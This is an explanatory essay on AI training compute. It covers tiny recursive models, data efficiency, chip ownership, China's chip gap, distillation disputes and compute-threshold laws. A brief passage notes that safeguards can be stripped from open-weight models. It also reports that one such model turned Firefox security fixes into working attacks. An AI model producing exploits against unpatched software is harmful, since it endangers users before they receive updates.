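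The best-known evidence for tiny systems comes from the older ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 tests. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a two-layer network with 7 million parameters built for such puzzles.

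TRM keeps a draft answer and a scratchpad of numbers. The network updates the scratchpad six times and then the answer once, and it runs this cycle three times in each round. The network has two layers and runs for up to 16 rounds, so its effective depth is up to 2 × 7 × 3 × 16 = 672 layers.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
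| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion (estimate) | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| Grok 4 with custom software | 1.7 trillion (estimate) | 79.6% | 29.4% |

Training TRM took four H100s about three days, or 288 chip-hours, which would cost less than $600 at $2 an hour. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, took nearly 10,000 times as many chip-hours. TRM won the top paper award in the competition described in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) later replaced TRM's separate answer and scratchpad with a single state, parts of which change slowly, and raised the scores to 50.0% and 8.3%.

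But these models are very narrow. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that they train on the example pairs from the test puzzles. When a model then has to solve a puzzle's new grid, it sees a learned label for that puzzle instead of the examples, so it can't attempt an unfamiliar puzzle without more training. The language models in the table read the examples as part of the question. TRM also gets 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and gives the most common answer. It can't write text, and a variant without attention solved 87.4% of very hard sudokus but none of the mazes.

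Recursion may not be the main reason for TRM's scores. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde matched TRM on ARC-AGI-1 and reached 7% on ARC-AGI-2 with a small ordinary Transformer, trained for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. Like TRM, this model trained on the examples from the test puzzles, so much of the saving may come from that training.

Tiny recursive models had reached only single or low double-digit scores on ARC-AGI-2 when *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) appeared. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the ARC Prize competition a year later scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous winner. Entries must run offline with limited computing time, so the winning system needs little compute to run. That does not show how much compute it took to create, because an entrant can start from an open-weight model whose developer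 has already paid for pretraining.

### Learning more from the same text

Experiments with a fixed amount of ordinary text allow a better comparison with people. Kim and colleagues trained their models on 200 million tokens, or about 160 million words, and set no limit on compute. With the usual settings, the loss got no lower than 3.75. With their stronger penalty on large parameter values, it would fall to 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

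They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Each model probably picks up somewhat different patterns. Three models of 300 million parameters together beat the predicted limit for a single model of any size. Extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models gives a loss of 3.17, which ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match. The measured gain, from five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text.

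Saving text this way takes a lot of compute. If each of the five models made at least eight passes through the text, as the best single model of that size did, the 6ND rule gives a total of at least 6.7 × 10^19 FLOP. Training one model on the same text at the Chinchilla ratio would take 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP, over 5,000 times less, but that model would have only 10 million parameters and be much worse. The result can still take little compute to run, since distilling eight 300-million-parameter models into one kept 83% of their advantage. The method also worked on mathematical text, where a group of models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens outperformed a model trained in the ordinary way on 73 billion.

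Even so, a fivefold saving closes only about a seventh of the gap with people on a logarithmic scale. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) found a further gain from synthetic text. Adding 32 rewritten versions of each document reduced the real text needed by a factor of 1.48, and inserting explanations of how each passage leads to the next reduced it by a factor of 1.80. However, the additions were generated by Llama 3.1 8B, which was itself trained on trillions of tokens. The researchers think the gain does not come purely from copying the larger model's knowledge, but they could not afford to train a capable generator from scratch.

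It is unclear whether such savings would last at the frontier. The 2025 fits, based on up to 1.6 billion tokens, predict roughly the same gain at every scale. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found instead that repeated text loses value as models and datasets grow. In their formula, the most that endless repetition can add, as a multiple of the original text, is

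R = 56,000 × (D/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41.

At 20 tokens per parameter, R is about 4 for a model with 600 million parameters, so repetition can make the text worth up to five times its size. For a 70-billion-parameter model like Chinchilla, R is only about 0.6. That second figure is an extrapolation to a model more than a hundred times larger than any Qin and colleagues trained, and they did not test groups of models. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a method that works on 200 million tokens would work equally well on trillions.

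### What would count as replacing scale?

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish two versions of the claim that scaling works. The weaker version, that error falls as a power law with compute, could be proved wrong. The stronger version adds that new abilities will emerge unexpectedly, and it can't be tested because it doesn't specify which abilities or when. Sutskever's prediction that something important will be missing can't be tested either, unless he names a task that scaled-up models will fail.

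A convincing replacement would have to match the best models of its time on a broad range of tasks, including ones its developers didn't choose, with perhaps a hundredth of the training compute. A tenth would not be enough, because by most estimates ordinary progress in methods cuts compute needs tenfold within one to two years. The total should include the compute used for any teacher model or text generator, and the advantage would have to hold in large training runs.

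None of the designs described here has met that standard. TRM is far too narrow, and the groups of models need less text but not less compute. Magic's 50-fold saving comes closer because it involved general pretraining, but the model it matched was not at the frontier, and the critics want to replace pretraining on text.

Even a design that met the standard might increase the importance of scale. If it needed a thousandth of the compute, a run of 10^26 FLOP would do what now takes 10^29 FLOP. A company that could afford such a run would have little reason to stop at a small model unless the new design stopped improving with size. TRM did reach such a limit. Doubling its layers while roughly halving its recursions lowered its sudoku score from 87.4% to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the cause was too little data. TRM had only 1,000 original sudokus to learn from, and a general learner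 would have far more data.

A better learner could also move the demand for compute from training to use. Sutskever imagines a superintelligent 15-year-old that knows little at first but can learn any job. Patel suggests that copies of it could learn every job in the economy at once and then combine what they learned. The original might take little compute to train, but millions of copies learning all day would need a great deal.

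## Who can afford to build these systems?

Five American developers had more than a third of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and most of the strongest models come from them. Building models that are slightly behind theirs costs far less. Chinese companies have come within months of the strongest models using a small fraction of the compute, partly by training on the outputs of American models. Anyone who can rent a few chips can adapt a model that another developer has released.

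### Who has the chips

Epoch AI estimates how much computing power each of the five developers rents or uses, expressed as a number of H100s. The last column shows how long the example run of 10^26 FLOP would take on all of a developer's chips, if each H100 performed the 4 × 10^14 operations a second assumed earlier.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
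|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 40 hours |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 44 hours |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 58 hours |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 70 hours |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 113 hours |

In practice the chips are spread across many sites and are also used for other work. OpenAI, for example, used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users. Even so, the times show that a run of this size is a small job for any of the five companies. A much smaller company could rent enough chips for one such run, but it could not afford the thousands of experiments that come before it or the capacity to serve a billion users afterwards.

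Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but buyers need time to install them. About 16 million were working if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI therefore puts OpenAI's share of the world's operating AI compute at 10 to 15%. The five estimates in the table add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million. Much of the rest is used to recommend posts and advertisements, generate images or run the models of smaller companies.

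The leading companies' share of the world's AI computing power is probably rising. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's total tripled. In a deliberately simple illustration, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the total, and that their computing power keeps quadrupling each year while the world's triples. Their share would reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

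### Renting from rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, equivalent to 5 million H100s.

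Some companies that rent out computing power also compete with their customers. Google sells computing power to Anthropic while its own lab, DeepMind, builds rival models. SpaceXAI has agreed to rent Anthropic all of its first Colossus data centre and part of the second, for up to $15 billion a year. A cloud company could favour its own lab when chips are scarce, but it would then lose one of its largest customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have also each signed with several suppliers, which makes it harder for any one of them to put pressure on either lab.

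The cloud companies in turn depend on chip suppliers, and most rely mainly on Nvidia. Google is the exception, since its own TPU chips provide almost 4 million of its 5 million H100 equivalents. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Those chips had the computing power of 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's entire fleet nine months earlier. A developer can reach the frontier without owning a chip factory or even a data centre, but it needs enough revenue or investment to sign contracts worth tens of billions of dollars.

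### What 30 gigawatts would mean for a country

Epoch AI forecast in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that AI data centres in the United States would need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. The table compares 30 GW with several countries' average power generation and with the 3.3 GW that Epoch AI expected the largest planned site to need.

| Country | 30 GW, as a share of power generation | One 3.3 GW site |
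|---|---|---|
| United States | 5% | 0.5% |
| China | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| Japan | 25% | 2.5% |
| France | 50% | 5% |
| Britain | 90% | 9% |

Britain could not host an AI industry of the size planned in America without nearly doubling its electricity supply. It could still train a strong model, because the example run draws 140 MW for a month, less than half a percent of British generation. France or Japan could also host a frontier company with one or two very large sites, though supplying several gigawatts to a single region would be difficult.

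Although these percentages favour China, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, Rhodium Group, 2026) rates China ahead in energy, the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing, and the two sides level in AI models.

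### China's shortage of chips

Chinese companies legally owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, roughly as much as Anthropic alone was using. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips add 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Including them would raise China's share to between 8 and 10%. Epoch AI notes that Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which American export controls generally permit.

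Huawei makes most of the AI chips that China produces. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about $79,000 per H100 equivalent, compared with $50,000 at New Carlisle. The site has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, but it could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about five weeks if its chips trained models as efficiently as H100s do.

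Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, but only to serve users, according to a Bloomberg report cited by TechNode (2026). By Epoch AI's conversion for Horinger, those chips would equal about 78,000 H100s, less than a twentieth of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

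Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that figure could fall to about 1% by 2028. The main problem at first is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a combined gap of about 100-fold. That forecast assumes Huawei can't buy foreign memory, and Epoch AI is much less sure about the years after 2030.

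American export policy could change China's supply of AI computing power faster than Chinese factories can. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does as many operations a second as an H100, so the sale would also exceed China's entire stock of computing power at the end of 2025. In November 2026 Washington instead announced tighter restrictions.

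### How far behind the followers are

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than one would expect from China's share of AI chips. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier are also a useful guide to China's lag. The figures below come from Epoch AI, which considers the compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

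| Model | Released | Training compute, FLOP | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 about six months later with less than an eightieth of the compute, and came close to GPT-5 with about an eleventh. The index has an error of several points for each model, so the order in the table means little. Grok 4 was also inefficient for its size, but the pattern fits the high catch-up rates described earlier.

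Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on this index. The lag is longer on other tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months on cyber abilities and about seven on reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture. The UK's AI Security Institute put the cyber lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

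The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test, sometimes unintentionally because the questions are in their training data. The longer lag is therefore probably a better guide to how open models perform on unfamiliar work.

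The lag can also shrink suddenly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Those benchmarks didn't measure the cyber abilities Amodei was describing, so the results don't contradict his estimate, but K3 showed that a Chinese company could keep up in general ability with far fewer chips.

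### What distillation passes on

In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) produces worked solutions that a weaker model (the student) learns from but could rarely have found by itself. DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to teach several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models in this way. Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists the results on a mathematics competition (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and difficult science questions (GPQA).

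| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model kept most of the teacher model's skill at ordinary mathematics problems but scored less than half as high as the teacher on the harder tests. Distillation works best when the skill is narrow and the student isn't too small.

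Distillation is very cheap. According to Ho, about 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough. By the 6ND rule, training a 32-billion-parameter student on them takes 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 530 hours on one H100, which would cost around $1,000 to rent. That excludes what Alibaba had already paid to pretrain the student and what DeepSeek had paid for the teacher.

Ho considers whether a company with a tenth of a rival's compute could make up the difference by training more efficiently. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Inventing better methods doesn't favour the poorer company, which can run fewer experiments, and copying published methods helps both sides. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, favours the follower. Ho guesses that it cuts the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold, but probably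 not tenfold. The evidence is weak, because one of his main examples, Olmo 3, matched or beat similar open models with a sixth of the training tokens, but its developers also improved other parts of the process, so distillation may explain only part of the saving.

A student model also needs its own RL, because learning to act over many steps takes trial and error, which a collection of someone else's successful attempts only partly replaces. It needs access to a teacher, too, so followers would have less to learn from if the leading companies kept their best models to themselves or to selected customers.

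### The accusations of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as writing that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy".

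American companies had made similar accusations in February. Just Security reports that Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Ho cites an estimate that MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens. At $15 per million, the price of Kimi K3's output, that many tokens would cost $1.5 million, so the main obstacle is getting permission. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to train competitors.

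China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless. It called distillation a neutral and common technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese open models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies for it (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). Both sides may be right on the point each stresses, because a company can break a supplier's terms to use a common technique.

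Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Interconnects, a newsletter about language models, argues that Kimi K3 owes its strength to steady work on data, architecture and training, and at most a little to distillation.

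The published evidence shows that distillation happened on a large scale, but not what the models would have been like without it. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's architectures save compute independently of American outputs, and copying answers isn't enough to produce a model with 2.78 trillion parameters. But good examples help most with the hardest parts of training a modern agent. Ho's several-fold saving would make distillation a large factor but not the only one. If American companies block it, Chinese models' lag over the following year will be better evidence than either government's statements. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April that abilities gained this way might not last as detection improved (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

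### Universities and public computers

Universities and governments have trained large models too. In 2022 an international group of researchers used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on 366 billion tokens, which took about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus. They trained its larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, using about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

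Apertus used slightly more training compute than Kimi K2.5, but it performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 models from 2024. The Swiss team was probably limited less by the final training run than by a lack of the experiments, reinforcement learning and specialised data that companies pay for.

Public supercomputers could handle larger runs. JUPITER, a European machine in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips comparable to H100s. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take it four months if it did no other work. Isambard-AI in Britain, with about 5,400 such chips, would need a year and a half under the same condition. But many research groups share these machines. OpenAI also had about 70 times as much computing power as JUPITER at the end of 2025.

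University researchers have contributed more through methods and independent checks. Much of the evidence on how much models can gain from repeated text, and on how much of AI's progress compute explains, came from Stanford and MIT. University teams can also copy a breakthrough quickly. Ho cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. They are more limited when an experiment requires training a capable language model from scratch, which Kim and colleagues, for example, could not afford.

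### Pooling computers over the internet

Volunteers and small companies have tried to train models without a data centre by linking computers in different places, but slow connections are an obstacle. Ordinary training would require sending a full set of adjustments after every batch of text. For a model with 72 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, each upload takes more than three hours at 100 megabits a second.

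With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then compresses its changes and sends them to be combined with those from other sites. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 this way on three continents in 2024. Combining the copies once every 100 steps and sending 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones cut the traffic 400-fold. The model had 10 billion parameters and read a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. In early 2026, a more open network, which anyone with suitable hardware could join, finished training Covenant-72B. That model had 72 billion parameters and read about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

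That is eight times as much in a little over a year, but still about 200 times less than the example run and 1,000 times less than Grok 4's. Google trained its much larger Gemini Ultra model across several of its own data centres in 2023, but those had fast private connections between them. Pooling small computers may eventually let independent groups follow the frontier, but nothing so far suggests they could lead it.

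### Leading, following and adapting

Whether only the richest can compete depends on what a developer is trying to do. The table uses the chip speed and the rent of $2 an hour from the earlier example.

| Aim | Example | Training compute, FLOP | Chip rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead the frontier | A run at the limit Kaplan gave for most 2026 Claude models | 10^26 | $140 million |
| Follow it | Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | $8 million |
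| Adapt a released model | A 32-billion-parameter student of R1 | 7.7 × 10^20 | $1,000 |

The cost of renting computers for the final training run makes the frontier look more open than it is, because it excludes the research behind the run. No company has yet stayed at the frontier for long on a budget like Moonshot's, but K3 came close enough that it is too early to rule it out.

Perhaps a few dozen companies and some governments can follow the leading developers. Judging by Apertus, following still takes skilled researchers and experiments. Followers also earn less. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, so they will find it hard to pay for a larger share of the world's chips even if the United States lets them buy more.

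Almost anyone can adapt an existing model. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages and used these to improve a Qwen model. For much everyday work, an adapted or open-weight model is good enough. The technology chief of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

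A constant lag in months becomes more costly as progress speeds up. With METR's time horizon doubling every 3.6 months, a developer four months behind has a model that can handle tasks about half as long, and one nine months behind has a model that can handle tasks about a sixth as long. (This assumes that the lags measured on other tests also apply to the time horizon.)

### Is concentration a problem?

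People who worry about concentration point out that a few companies decide who may use the strongest models, at what price and for what purposes. Those companies can also use their best models in their own research before anyone else has access. Ho expects this early access to widen the gap between rich and poor developers in the next few years, even if their shares of the chips stay the same. Countries without frontier companies depend on foreign ones, and changing US rules on chip exports show how quickly a government can tighten or loosen access.

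There are good arguments for worrying less that only a few companies can afford to build these systems. Five rivals with similar numbers of chips are far from a monopoly, and cheaper competitors whose models are a few months behind limit what the leaders can charge. If the same chips were split among 50 companies, they would repeat many of each other's experiments. A few companies are also easier to supervise than hundreds, and Epoch AI points out that the cooling equipment of a large data centre is visible from space.

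Making strong models widely available has its own dangers. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Open weights also let researchers study a model and let a hospital run one without sending patients' records to another company.

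Much of this disagreement is about how much a lead of a few months matters. It matters little to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, but it could matter a great deal in cyberattacks, or in AI research itself if each model speeds up work on the next. The case for worrying is therefore strongest where the leading companies have abilities that they use but don't sell. Competition from followers is also less secure than it looks, because it depends on companies continuing to release their models. Alibaba and Meta, two of the best-known publishers of open-weight models, both moved towards closed releases in 2026.

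### Laws that count training compute

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra precautions. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must test it for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

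Compute has practical advantages as a test. A developer can estimate it before training begins, it is harder to manipulate than a benchmark score, and it spares small developers from having to prove that their models are harmless. The test worked reasonably well while the largest training runs produced the strongest models.

The link between training compute and capability has weakened. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 have similar scores on Epoch AI's index, but Grok 4 is above both the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the Californian one of 10^26, GPT-5 is probably above only the European one, and Kimi K2.5 is below both. Kimi K3 may have used about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP if its training compute grew in proportion to its active parameters, which would put it just above the European threshold and far below the Californian one. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models also fall below 10^26 FLOP, so California's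 rules for individual frontier models would not apply to them, though the company itself is covered if any of its models exceeded the threshold.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. Ho and colleagues' median catch-up estimate is that the compute needed to match an existing ability falls tenfold a year. If so, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP can be matched a year later with 10^25. Meanwhile, the threshold may cover more and more models that are no longer remarkable. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Those projections were based on the largest runs continuing to grow 4.6-fold a year, which now looks too fast. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models covered but also miss more of the efficient ones.

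Distillation and adaptation are even harder to cover with compute thresholds. A student model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train its teacher. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model at the 10^25 threshold, a third is over 4,000 times the compute used in the distillation example above. Neither threshold includes the computation a model uses while it answers.

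Hooker raised some of these objections in 2024, and newer models have strengthened them. The European law lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, and change the threshold itself. Lawmakers could also base a rule on a company's total spending on research compute, which would cover Anthropic however small its individual training runs became. That rule could still miss a company like Moonshot, and no rule lets a government take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.
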